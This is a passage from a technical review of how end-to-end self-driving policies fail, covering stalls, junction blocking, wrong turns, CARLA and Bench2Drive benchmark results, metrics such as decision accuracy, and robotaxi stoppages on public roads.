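Averaging therefore explains slow driving better than it explains a complete stall, because any weight on moving keeps the target speed above zero. The car stops completely because a second rule in the controller applies the brake fully once the confidence in stopping passes a threshold. With a 50% threshold and the same two speeds, the target speed is 16 km/h at 45% confidence in stopping, but at 55% the car stands still. If the scene doesn't change, the confidence may not change much either, and the car can stay there until whatever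 raised the confidence in stopping goes away.

Jaeger and colleagues tested four thresholds in towns withheld from training:

| Confidence that triggers full braking | Route completion (%) | Vehicle collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 ± 1 | 0.73 | 60 ± 6 |
| 40% | 96 ± 5 | 0.78 | 58 ± 1 |
| 33% | 96 ± 4 | 0.61 | 61 ± 3 |
| 25% | 95 ± 6 | 0.64 | 59 ± 3 |

The paper concludes that lower thresholds prevent collisions but somewhat reduce route completion by causing false braking. The reduction is plausible, but the differences in completion are smaller than the variation between training runs at three of the four settings.

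Some networks also made the opposite error, assigning such high confidence to their chosen speed that the car braked a few frames late behind another vehicle and hit it. Lowering the final system's target speeds by 2 m/s gave the car more time to brake but made it drive more slowly.

Some slowness comes from the expert that the policy learns to imitate. One such expert slows to 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, because it could not otherwise stop in time if the pedestrian ran into the road. A policy that drives slowly past a busy pavement may be imitating this expert correctly, even though a human driver behind it would call the slowness needless.

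### Cars that cannot move

A stall with throttle usually begins as a steering error. The car leaves its lane, hits a pole or a kerb, and stops. The policy still plans a path forward, so the controller keeps applying throttle. Backing away would free the car, but many policies cannot reverse. The policy from Wu and colleagues, for example, predicts throttle, brake and steering, but has no reverse gear.

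In a related case, Jaeger and colleagues deliberately steered cars onto the sidewalk. Two policies that used target points planned a path back to the lane and followed it, but a version of TransFuser that used navigation commands got stuck. They do not report its throttle, so the car may have been pushing against something, or the policy may have stopped applying throttle in a scene unlike its training data.

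A stall that begins with a collision can also turn into an inertia stall. After the car has been stuck against a pole for a few seconds, its speed input is zero and its view has stopped changing, as at a red light. A policy with the inertia problem may then release the throttle. An engineer who looks only at the last eight seconds would attribute the stall to inertia, although a collision caused it. A monitor should therefore keep the commands from before the car stopped.

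### Cars that block each other

At a junction, two cautious cars can each wait for the other to go first, even if neither has learned a shortcut. Jaeger and colleagues' expert is a hand-written program that assumes every other car will repeat its current action, simulates the next few moments, and stops if its own car would hit something. If two cars with this rule block each other in the middle of a junction, each predicts that the other will stay there, so neither moves.

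This expert was blocked 0.09 times per kilometre on Longest6 and 0.08 times per kilometre on the 1.5-kilometre routes in the withheld towns, or about one route in nine. Jaeger and colleagues do not give the causes. Inertia and copied actions can't be among them, because the expert did not learn from recordings. Traffic jams and standoffs are the most likely causes, so a policy's own blocked rate includes some stalls that better training might not prevent.

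Policies trained to imitate an expert do not necessarily learn these stalls. Jaeger and colleagues discarded every training route on which the expert scored below 100, so the network was not trained on any that ended in a blockage. Their final policy, TransFuser++, was blocked 0.06 times per kilometre on Longest6, slightly less often than its expert. It also hit four times as many vehicles as the expert did, so part of the difference may come from driving on where the expert would have waited.

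A car can also block traffic by entering a junction without room to leave it. Li and colleagues tested this at a junction with a yield sign. They placed a stationary vehicle beyond the junction on InterFuser's route, sent another vehicle towards the junction from the left, and repeated each set-up five times. They recorded a blockage when the tested car stopped partway across and obstructed the arriving vehicle.

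When the stationary vehicle was right at the exit, InterFuser drove in and blocked the junction in all 90 runs where the arriving vehicle started at least 5 metres away. Moving the stationary vehicle 2.3 metres further along prevented the blockage in all of those set-ups, although in most of them both cars were still in the junction at the same time. A careful driver would have waited at the yield sign until there was room on the other side.

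The results were more varied when the arriving vehicle started at the very edge of the junction:

| InterFuser's starting speed | Runs | Blocked the junction | Hit the arriving vehicle | Other unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 75 | 14 | 51 | 10 |
| 4 m/s | 75 | 38 | 6 | 31 |

In most of the other outcomes, InterFuser also stopped inside the junction while the arriving vehicle was there. Li and colleagues chose these set-ups because they are critical, so the counts don't indicate how often InterFuser blocks junctions in ordinary traffic. Identical runs sometimes ended in a blockage and sometimes in a collision, so the same decision to enter can lead to either.

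InterFuser also contains a hand-designed module that adjusts the planned speed to avoid nearby vehicles, so either the network or this module may have stopped the car. The module's braking is reasonable once another vehicle is in the way, but by then the car is already in the junction.

### Remedies and their costs

Codevilla and colleagues added a second task to their network: estimating the car's speed from the image features that it also used for driving. To do this well, the features have to capture signs of how fast a car should be moving, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. The driving output can then rely less on the measured speed. They compared otherwise similar policies on NoCrash:

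| Conditions | Traffic | Success without speed prediction (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | Empty | 92 ± 1 | 97 ± 2 |
| | Regular | 72 ± 5 | 83 ± 0 |
| | Dense | 28 ± 1 | 42 ± 2 |
| New town and weather | Empty | 66 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| | Regular | 54 ± 2 | 56 ± 2 |
| | Dense | 13 ± 4 | 24 ± 8 |

Speed prediction needs no extra labeling, because every recording already contains the speed. However, the gains in success rate can include fewer collisions as well as fewer stalls. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars stuck by inertia, and they describe the method as an incomplete solution.

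*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the policy the vehicle's state as a separate input token and adds a "stop/go" loss that trains an early stage of the network to predict whether the car should move. These changes almost eliminated time-outs on NoCrash, although a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights.

The same work suggests that stopped cars escape when their view changes. In traffic, the view changes when the car ahead pulls away, but in an empty town nothing changes around a stopped car, so nothing prompts the network to revise its output. The large gain from speed prediction in the new empty town fits this account. In the familiar town, however, the gain was smallest when the streets were empty, so differences in traffic can't explain the whole pattern.

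Removing the speed input would break the inertia loop. But a single camera image doesn't show how fast the car is going, and Codevilla and colleagues argue that without the speed, a policy can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Using several frames would restore that information, but it would also restore the clues that make copying possible.

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the history and remove only the harmful part. During training, a second network tries to recover the expert's previous action *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> from the policy's internal features *e*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the policy learns features that defeat it. The second network also receives the correct current action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>. In effect, training maximizes the remaining uncertainty

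$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

The condition on *a*<sub>*t*</sub> matters because the previous and current actions are usually the same. Erasing everything about the previous action would also erase most of what the policy needs to choose the current one. With the condition, the method penalizes only information about the previous action that the current one doesn't share. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements on their robot tasks, but the training process is more delicate, with two networks trained against each other.

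De Haan and colleagues looked for the true causes by experiment. With *n* input features there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets of causes, or about a billion for 30 features. They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. This took tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. They did not test the method on driving. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticizes the exponential growth in complexity and proposes a causal method specifically for the inertia problem.

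Closed-loop training weakens the correlation by changing the training data. When the policy gets stuck at a green light, an expert labels the resulting frames with the correct action. At ten frames a second, a 20-second stall adds 200 examples in which zero speed is paired with throttle, compared with about five from a normal start. DAgger, the standard method of this type, repeats the cycle as the policy improves. It requires an expert that can label any situation the policy gets into. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, it needed hundreds of labels for a simple task and tens of thousands for the simulated hopper.

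Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's labels with a reward, and the policy learns by trial and error. Codevilla and colleagues note that this typically takes millions of trials. The reward also has to give the policy a reason to keep driving. Under CARLA's old scoring rule, a policy could score higher on a long route by stopping for good.

A creep rule restarts a stalled car without changing the network. When the car has stood still for longer than a set limit, the controller overrides the policy with light throttle for a second or two. This is often enough because the network's speed input is no longer zero. The rule takes a few lines of code and needs no new training.

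The rule's main drawback is that a timer can't distinguish a stall from a necessary stop. If the limit is shorter than a long red light, the rule pushes the car into cross traffic. A limit of a minute or more avoids most such cases but leaves the car standing that long each time it stalls. Checking for obstacles ahead makes the rule safer but doesn't detect a vehicle approaching from the side. If the car is stuck against a pole, the rule only adds throttle when the car already has too much.

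Creep rules also make stalls harder to count. If a policy freezes for 60 seconds at every green light until the creep rule moves the car forward, it never reaches CARLA's 180-second limit, so its blocked rate is zero. A progress monitor with a 10-second limit would raise an alarm at every one of those lights. Engineers should therefore log each creep-rule intervention as a policy failure.

### Stalls in later policies

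On the withheld-town routes, TransFuser++ was never blocked, while the retrained TransFuser was blocked 0.21 times per kilometre and Wu and colleagues' policy 0.19 times. TransFuser++ takes the car's speed as an input, so a policy can use that input and still avoid long stalls. This result can't be credited to the network alone, because the blocked rate measures the network and its controller together. The rate also excludes stops shorter than three minutes.

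Time-outs can reveal some of those shorter stops. On Longest6, InterFuser and TransFuser++ shared the lowest blocked rate, 0.06 per kilometre, but InterFuser timed out 0.52 times per kilometre, more often than any other policy in the comparison. A low top speed doesn't fully explain this, because Li and colleagues later measured 18 km/h for InterFuser and only 14.4 km/h for TransFuser, which had 0.06 time-outs per kilometre. Unless the tested versions differed, InterFuser probably spent much more of its time waiting or crawling.

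Li and colleagues' 2025 tests also show that this waiting isn't simple inertia. The tests started InterFuser from a standstill where its road merged into a larger one, and varied the distance of an approaching car. With open road ahead, InterFuser stayed still when the other car was within 10 metres and set off in nearly every run when it was 12.5 metres away or more. A car caught in the inertia loop would have stayed still at every distance.

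The same policy, InterFuser, blocked the yield-sign junction in all 90 runs where there was no room at the exit. Speed prediction, a stop/go loss and a creep rule all make a stationary car more likely to start, and none of them would have kept InterFuser out of that junction.

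## Which failures are most common in simulation

An engineer who has time to write only a few properties should start with the most common failures. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LMDrive a monitor that checks whether the car turns in the wrong direction or gets stuck. They described these failures as "the dominant VLA failure modes identified by" Wu and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues.

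Those two studies don't support the claim. They tested CARLA policies from 2022 and 2023, none of which was a VLA. Both models from Wu and colleagues hit other vehicles more often per kilometre than they got stuck. Jaeger and colleagues found frequent route deviations, but only when the network received navigation commands instead of target points. *Causal Scene Narration* attributes failures at junctions to the target-point shortcut, but that shortcut makes policies cut turns and take wrong turns less often.

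Li, Zhang and colleagues also name four causes of route failure that dominate their own 16 CARLA routes: a stopped obstacle in the car's path, a red light, a road user crossing or merging, and speeding. Wrong turns and stalls aren't on that list, and the checks for them raised no alarms in 96 route runs. Both may still have occurred, because LMDrive completed only 48.3% of the distance on average, and running a red light or speeding doesn't end a route in CARLA. Something else must have cut many routes short, such as a deviation, a blockage or a time-out. The categories can overlap, because a car that waits behind a stopped obstacle for three minutes counts as blocked.

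*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that route deviations, such as wrong turns, ended about half of LMDrive's routes but hardly any of those driven by InterFuser, MILE and TransFuser.

### How the unit changes the order

Suppose a policy drives ten routes of two kilometres each. Five end halfway, when the car takes a wrong turn. It finishes the other five but hits three vehicles on each of three routes. Over the 15 kilometres driven, that is 0.33 deviations and 0.60 vehicle collisions per kilometre, so collisions look nearly twice as common. Counted by route, deviations are more common, occurring on five routes while collisions occur on three. Deviations also lower the score more under CARLA's version 2.1, by an average of 25 points per route against about 20 for collisions.

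The share of routes on which a policy takes a wrong branch also depends on how many intersections each route has. According to Atasever and colleagues, routes in CARLA's Town05 Short set have three intersections each and those in Town05 Long have ten. A policy that takes the wrong branch at 5% of intersections would go wrong on about 14% of the short routes and 40% of the long ones. Bench2Drive's short routes contain one scenario each, so many of them may have no intersection where a policy could take the wrong branch.

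Counting failures per scenario removes the effect of distance, but the result then depends on which scenarios the benchmark contains.

### Tests that a safe driver could pass

A high collision count may include crashes that the car could not have avoided. CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 stages ten types of hazard. Li, Sifakis and colleagues point out that in five of them, another road user breaks the rules, or the road or signals behave abnormally. In one type, the simulator gives the tested car and the crossing traffic a green light at the same time. The Leaderboard applies the same penalty whether or not the car could have avoided the crash.

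Their critical-configuration tests remove this doubt. Each test involves at most three vehicles: the tested car approaching a crossing or merge, a vehicle arriving on the road with priority, and a stationary vehicle beyond the exit. To find out what each policy's car could physically do, the researchers first placed an obstacle ahead and moved it further away until the car stopped without hitting it. This gave the braking distance *B*(*v*) at speed *v*. On a clear road, they measured the time *AT*(*v*, *x*) the car took to cover a distance *x* starting at speed *v*, and the speed *AV*(*v*, *x*) it reached.

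If the car starts at speed *v*<sub>e</sub> and distance *x*<sub>e</sub> from the crossing, it can stop safely when *B*(*v*<sub>e</sub>) ≤ *x*<sub>e</sub>. It can safely go ahead of the arriving vehicle when

$$v_l \cdot AT(v_e, x_e + c) \le x_a \quad \text{and} \quad B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) \le x_f$$

Here *c* is the length of the crossing, *v*<sub>l</sub> is the speed limit on the other road, *x*<sub>a</sub> is the arriving vehicle's distance, and *x*<sub>f</sub> is the free road beyond the exit. The left-hand condition ensures that the car can clear the crossing before a vehicle driving at the limit arrives. If the car needs six seconds to clear the crossing and the limit is 10 m/s, the arriving vehicle must start at least 60 metres away. The right-hand condition ensures that the car has room to brake behind the stationary vehicle. The smallest distances that satisfy both conditions define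 the hardest case in which going first is still safe. For a merge, the arriving vehicle also needs room to brake behind the car that has joined its lane.

Traffic lights need a different calculation. The light turns yellow as the test begins and stays yellow for three seconds, and the cross traffic gets a green light two seconds after that. The car must either stop or enter the intersection during the yellow and leave before the cross traffic gets its green.

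A program then varies the distances around these critical values to narrow down the point at which the car switches from waiting to going. A policy can get this transition wrong by going without enough time, or by entering and then stopping halfway, as InterFuser did at the yield-sign junction, which breaks the researchers' rule against stopping inside the crossing. Overcaution is harder to detect, because a car that waits despite having ample room is labelled "safe caution" and not counted as a violation. To find it, an engineer would have to compare the point where the car switches with the calculated one.

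Li, Sifakis and colleagues found safety problems in all four policies. The cars were also slow, with LMDrive and MILE reaching at most 23.4 km/h, and the researchers warn that low speeds can hide flaws. Because the tests concentrate on the hardest passable cases, they show which failures a policy can produce, but not which would be most common in ordinary driving.

### Obstacles cost more than junctions

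Atasever and colleagues scored their eight planners separately on each staged scenario. Five scenarios involve turning or crossing at a junction, and seven put something in the car's way, such as roadworks, an opening door or a crashed vehicle. The table shows average route completion, infraction penalty and driving score for five of the planners.

| Planner | Junctions: completion (%) | Penalty | Score | Obstacles: completion (%) | Penalty | Score |
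|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 82.9 | 0.96 | 79.3 | 57.4 | 0.55 | 33.7 |
| InterFuser | 67.7 | 0.59 | 47.6 | 19.1 | 0.35 | 9.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' policy | 58.2 | 0.48 | 24.4 | 16.3 | 0.39 | 6.3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 83.0 | 0.82 | 75.1 | 69.6 | 0.41 | 32.8 |
| PDM-Lite | 88.6 | 0.80 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 0.54 | 35.9 |

All eight planners scored lower at obstacles than at junctions. PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert that reads the positions of road users from the simulator, still lost about half its score, so poor perception can't be the whole explanation. InterFuser and the policy of Wu and colleagues covered less than a fifth of the distance in the obstacle scenarios. They may have stopped behind the obstacle or got stuck against it, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

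Some failures incur no penalties. In the scenario where an opposing vehicle runs a red light, four planners, including TransFuser++, each covered exactly 14.6% of the route without a penalized infraction. They probably stopped there and never moved again, though leaving the route would produce the same numbers. A count of collisions would miss all four failures, even though CARLA's designers built the scenario around a likely collision.

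Results on long routes need careful interpretation. TransFuser++ completed 89% of the distance on Town05 Long but only 4.6% on Longest6, although the routes are of similar length. Atasever and colleagues had adapted TransFuser++'s old code to a newer version of CARLA, so a technical fault seems at least as likely to explain the drop as poor driving by the policy.

### Commitment and competence

Fail2Drive, a 2026 benchmark by Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, pairs familiar routes with versions that differ in one way, for 200 routes in all. It reports that the success rate of leading policies drops by an average of 22.8% on the altered versions. The drop shows that small changes cause failures, but not whether the car drove into the altered part of the scene or refused to pass it.

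In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) reuse several of Fail2Drive's scenarios to separate the two. They vary one measured quantity in small steps to see where the car's behaviour changes. In their main test, two parked cars narrow the road from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps. The tested car is 1.84 metres wide, and they label any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked to allow for its mirrors and some clearance. Each policy drives every width three times with different traffic.

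For each width *x* they estimate two probabilities. *Commitment* is the probability that the car attempts the gap, and *competence* is the probability that it passes without touching anything:

$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr(\text{attempt} \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr(\text{clean pass} \mid x)$$

The *failure boundary* on each curve is the width at which the probability crosses one half. A fitted logistic curve gives this width when outcomes are mixed. If the outcomes separate completely by width, the boundary is midway between the two widths on either side of the change. At widths where commitment is higher than competence, the car keeps attempting gaps that it can't get through cleanly.

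TFv6, the policy from Nguyen and colleagues' *LEAD*, attempted gaps from 2.82 metres and passed cleanly from 2.84 metres, so there was almost no range of widths at which it tried but failed to pass cleanly. It stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, but it also refused the gap in eight of the 24 runs where it would have fitted. PDM-Lite was more cautious, and began both attempting gaps and passing cleanly at 3.14 metres. HiP-AD, a policy with six cameras, attempted gaps from 2.19 metres but passed cleanly only from 2.51 metres.

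SimLingo and BridgeDrive always drove at the gap, even when the parked cars closed it completely. SimLingo needed 3.38 metres to pass cleanly, and BridgeDrive, which generates its trajectories with a diffusion model, needed 2.90 metres.

### How hitting a parked car can raise the score

SimLingo hit the obstacle in all 12 of its blocked runs and got the highest driving score of any policy on those widths:

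| Policy | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Score, passable widths | Score, blocked widths | Score, all widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 11 | 87.7 | 39.2 | 71.5 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 76.0 | 36.1 | 62.7 |
| PDM-Lite | 12 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 59.2 |

SimLingo scored lower than TransFuser++ and TFv6 on passable widths. Its overall average was higher than theirs only because of the runs in which it drove into a parked car.

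The scoring rule explains how this can happen. A car that stops in front of the gap without infractions after 40% of the route scores 40, while one that forces its way through and finishes the route with one vehicle collision scores 60 under CARLA's old rule and 58.8 under version 2.1. A second collision would lower that score to 36 or 41.7, so the advantage shrinks or disappears. BridgeDrive also went through every time but averaged only 36.1. It pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. Repeated collisions or unfinished routes could account for its lower score.

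*Decision accuracy* gives credit for stopping when the way is blocked. It averages the share of passable cases that the car passes cleanly and the share of blocked cases in which it stops:

$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Pr(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\right]$$

A policy that never moves scores 0.50, because it gets every blocked case right and every passable case wrong. A policy that always goes also scores 0.50 if it never touches anything on the passable cases.

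The measure covers the parked-car test and two others, in which the tested car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. Bulat and colleagues varied the speed of the oncoming cars in one and their spacing in the other. They used recordings to measure how long the crossing stayed clear between cars, and compared this with the time the tested car needs to cross from a standstill, plus a half-second margin. Waiting was the correct decision if even a car that was already rolling couldn't cross in time. They separately scored the gaps that only a rolling car could use.

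| Policy | Average driving score | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Stops at blocked widths | Waits for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 79.8 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 |
| PlanT 2.0, best version | 72.6 | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
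| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 |

The intervals for PDM-Lite and TFv6 just overlap, so it isn't certain which ranks higher. The bottom of the ranking is clearer, with HiP-AD, SimLingo and BridgeDrive all doing worse than a car that never moves. TransFuser++ stopped for every blocked gap between parked cars but never waited for oncoming traffic, so a policy can learn to stop for a stationary obstacle without learning to yield to a moving one.

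The labels depend on conventions, especially for moving traffic. Bulat and colleagues varied the half-second margin between zero and one second, and also tried counting a 2.07-metre gap as passable. PDM-Lite stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, but the order of the policies in between changed. The results are also noisy, with three runs per width and some variation even under a fixed seed. When they repeated one run five times with the same traffic seed, it ended in one of two ways, with a driving score of 53.7 or 32.2.

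### The same policy stops in one test and crashes in another

How often each failure appears depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, as the five driving tests with stationary objects show. In one, a vending machine juts 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane but leaves enough room to pass. TFv6 hit it in all 36 runs, while TransFuser++ refused to pass 25 times, passed cleanly eight times and hit it three times. In another, the machine stands beside two waste bins on an otherwise open road. TransFuser++ passed cleanly every time, and TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. TFv6's most common failure was therefore collision in the first test and refusal to pass in the second.

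PDM-Lite also hit the vending machine in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from its demonstrations, so they may have inherited the error, although Bulat and colleagues don't establish this.

TFv6's refusals near the bins didn't increase with difficulty. They began at the easiest settings, where nothing reached into the lane, and the car passed cleanly every time only at the hardest setting. Bulat and colleagues think it reacted to the clutter rather than the available space. When they placed 14 objects the same distance into a wide road, TFv6 refused to pass in four of 42 runs, all at the vending machine or a plastic chair. Three runs per object are too few to establish the cause.

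This irregularity makes it hard to locate a single boundary. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy *rational* if passing a hard test means that it also passes the easier ones. Most of the eight driving systems tested either weren't rational in this sense or failed a related requirement, that a car which can complete a manoeuvre can also complete it when started from any point along the way. Bulat and colleagues found the same problem in tests with oncoming traffic, where TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided at long gaps as well as short ones. BridgeDrive's competence boundary on the speed test could lie anywhere between 4.18 and 8.19 seconds, a range too wide to give a monitor a usable threshold.

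Further training can also replace one failure with another. Bulat and colleagues applied their method to a warehouse robot that has to pass through gaps between stacks of cartons. Before retraining, the robot stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was blocked, but it passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 runs where it would have fitted. After they fine-tuned the whole network on examples from other gaps, it passed cleanly in all 35 but hit the cartons in all 15 blocked runs. A developer who tracked only needless stops would have missed these collisions.

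### AgentMoT's failures on Bench2Drive

*AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores in a recent comparison on Bench2Drive. It combines three ways of planning in one network: direct action, action informed by a language model, and action informed by a prediction of the surrounding traffic. The language model can also hand control to one of several programmed skills, such as passing an obstruction or yielding to an emergency vehicle. The system reached a driving score of 94.48 and drove 85.45% of the 220 routes without losing any points. On a newer set of 220 routes, it scored 92.33 and drove 82.73% without losing any points.

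Huang and colleagues gave a GPT model the trajectories, system decisions and CARLA infraction records from failed training runs. The GPT model attributed each failure to the planned action, the choice among the three planners, the language model's decision or the execution of a skill. It separately recorded events that originated in the scenario. Developers can use these attributions to identify which component to repair. Huang and colleagues don't sort the failures into wrong turns, stalls and collisions, and they give no totals for the categories they do use.

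The three planners often fail on the same routes. At least one planner lost points on 61 of 139 training routes, and all three lost points on 32 of those. The true overlap may be larger, because only 81 routes had runs from all three. Switching between planners can't be relied on to fix the 32 shared failures, so the developers added the programmed skills.

Bench2Drive sorts its routes into overlapping groups by the ability they test. The published success rates convert into the following numbers of failed routes:

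| Ability | Routes | Failed without skills | Failed with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 45 | 13 | 5 |
| Merging | 80 | 24 | 17 |
| Emergency braking | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Giving way | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 95 | 29 | 5 |
| All routes | 220 | 58 | 32 |

Without skills, giving-way routes had the highest failure rate, at 60%, but traffic-sign routes accounted for the most failures. With skills, merging routes had both the highest failure rate and the most failures, 17 of 32. Older policies show a different pattern of failures. SimLingo succeeded on 53% of giving-way routes, 54% of merging routes and 57% of overtaking routes, but on 88% of emergency-braking routes.

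Huang and colleagues report success by ability and not by infraction, so their results narrow down where the strongest policy fails but don't show what it did wrong. A failed merging route, for example, may have ended in a collision, or the car may have waited too long for a gap.

### The counts side by side

The studies use different units and tests, so the numbers within a column of this table aren't comparable. The table does show which failures each study found in which generation of policy.

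| Policy | Year | Study | Unit | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-only model | 2022 | Wu and colleagues | Per km | Vehicle collisions 0.85, blocked 0.77 |
| TransFuser, retrained | 2023 | Jaeger and colleagues | Per km | Deviations 0.86 with commands, 0.00 with target points |
| InterFuser, MILE, TransFuser | 2022–23 | Li, Sifakis and colleagues | Per route | Deviations ended 4 of 360 |
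| LMDrive (VLA) | 2024 | Li, Sifakis and colleagues | Per route | Deviations ended 61 of 120 |
| TransFuser++ | 2023 | Atasever and colleagues | Score per scenario | Junctions 79.3, obstacles 33.7 |
| SimLingo (VLA) | 2025 | Bulat and colleagues | Per staged run | Hit the obstacle in 12 of 12 blocked runs, didn't wait for 29 of 29 short gaps |
| TFv6 | 2025 | Bulat and colleagues | Per staged run | Refused 8 of 24 passable gaps, didn't wait for 23 of 29 short gaps |
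| AgentMoT | 2026 | Huang and colleagues | Per route | 32 of 220 lost points, 17 of them merging routes |

Route deviations are frequent in two rows, and in both the policy received its route as commands. LMDrive's commands are written instructions such as "turn left at intersection". Wrong turns may well be the leading failure for policies that follow commands, particularly on long routes with many junctions. There is little sign of this problem in policies that steer by target points.

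The evidence that stalls dominate is weaker. In the results from Wu and colleagues, stalls are nearly as common as vehicle collisions, and might be more common if counted by route. TFv6's refusals show that needless stops persist in newer policies. But in the tests by Bulat and colleagues, the learned policies more often made the opposite mistake and drove on when they should have waited. That result partly reflects the choice of tests, because most benchmarks contain few situations in which a car should stay stopped for longer than a red light lasts.

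These studies don't count deviations, stalls and collisions on the same set of routes for SimLingo or AgentMoT. Ranking the failures of such policies would require a log of what ended each route and how many junctions, obstacles and gaps in traffic the car encountered.

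## Stalls, wrong turns and rule violations on public roads

Public road records consist mainly of crash reports, drivers' complaints, recall notices, company filings and news coverage, and don't include a log of that kind. They are a poor basis for ranking failures, but they show which ones have disrupted traffic or put people at risk, and sometimes they give a cause.

### The San Francisco power outage

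On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the affected area.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reported 1,593 stoppage events to the CPUC for the peak of the outage. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that only about 800 Waymo cars entered the outage zone, so there were about two stoppages per car. However, both SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describe the events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

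Waymo explained the stops in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that replies came late, and the cars waited at junctions.

A small shortage of staff can produce long delays. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 are on shift and each reply takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 160 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 14 minutes, a new request has to wait two minutes, and every request from then on produces a stoppage event.

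More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself, presumably after a reply. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. According to SFCTA, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

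Lost connections and robotaxis blocking one another may also have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection can't reach remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. A prompt reply to a blocked car may not help, because the car in front has to move first.

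Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also told the city's supervisors that it had revised its response to outages and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it didn't say how many people it had added.

### Stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) quotes the police as blaming a "system malfunction", without further detail. Nobody was hurt, but one passenger reported being stuck for over 90 minutes, according to Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли*. A hundred cars are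 unlikely to make separate driving errors on the same evening, so a fault in something they shared, such as a server or a software update, is more likely.

San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July led to a smaller stoppage. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that about a dozen Waymos got stuck among crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures, and that some waited so long that their batteries ran out. Roadside crews and tow trucks removed them. Human drivers were caught in the same jam, so at least part of the waiting was unavoidable.

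Waymo's cars have failed in floods both by driving into the water and by stopping in or near it. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars stopped in or near standing water, one of them in the middle of a crosswalk. Waymo had not explained the stops when Engadget published *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The update may have made the cars more hesitant, or they may judge water depth badly. Counting only stalls or only cars driven into water would miss part of the problem.

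### Red lights and wrong lanes under Tesla's software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether it breaks traffic laws. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, of which 14 were crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed. The agency described three groups of behaviour:

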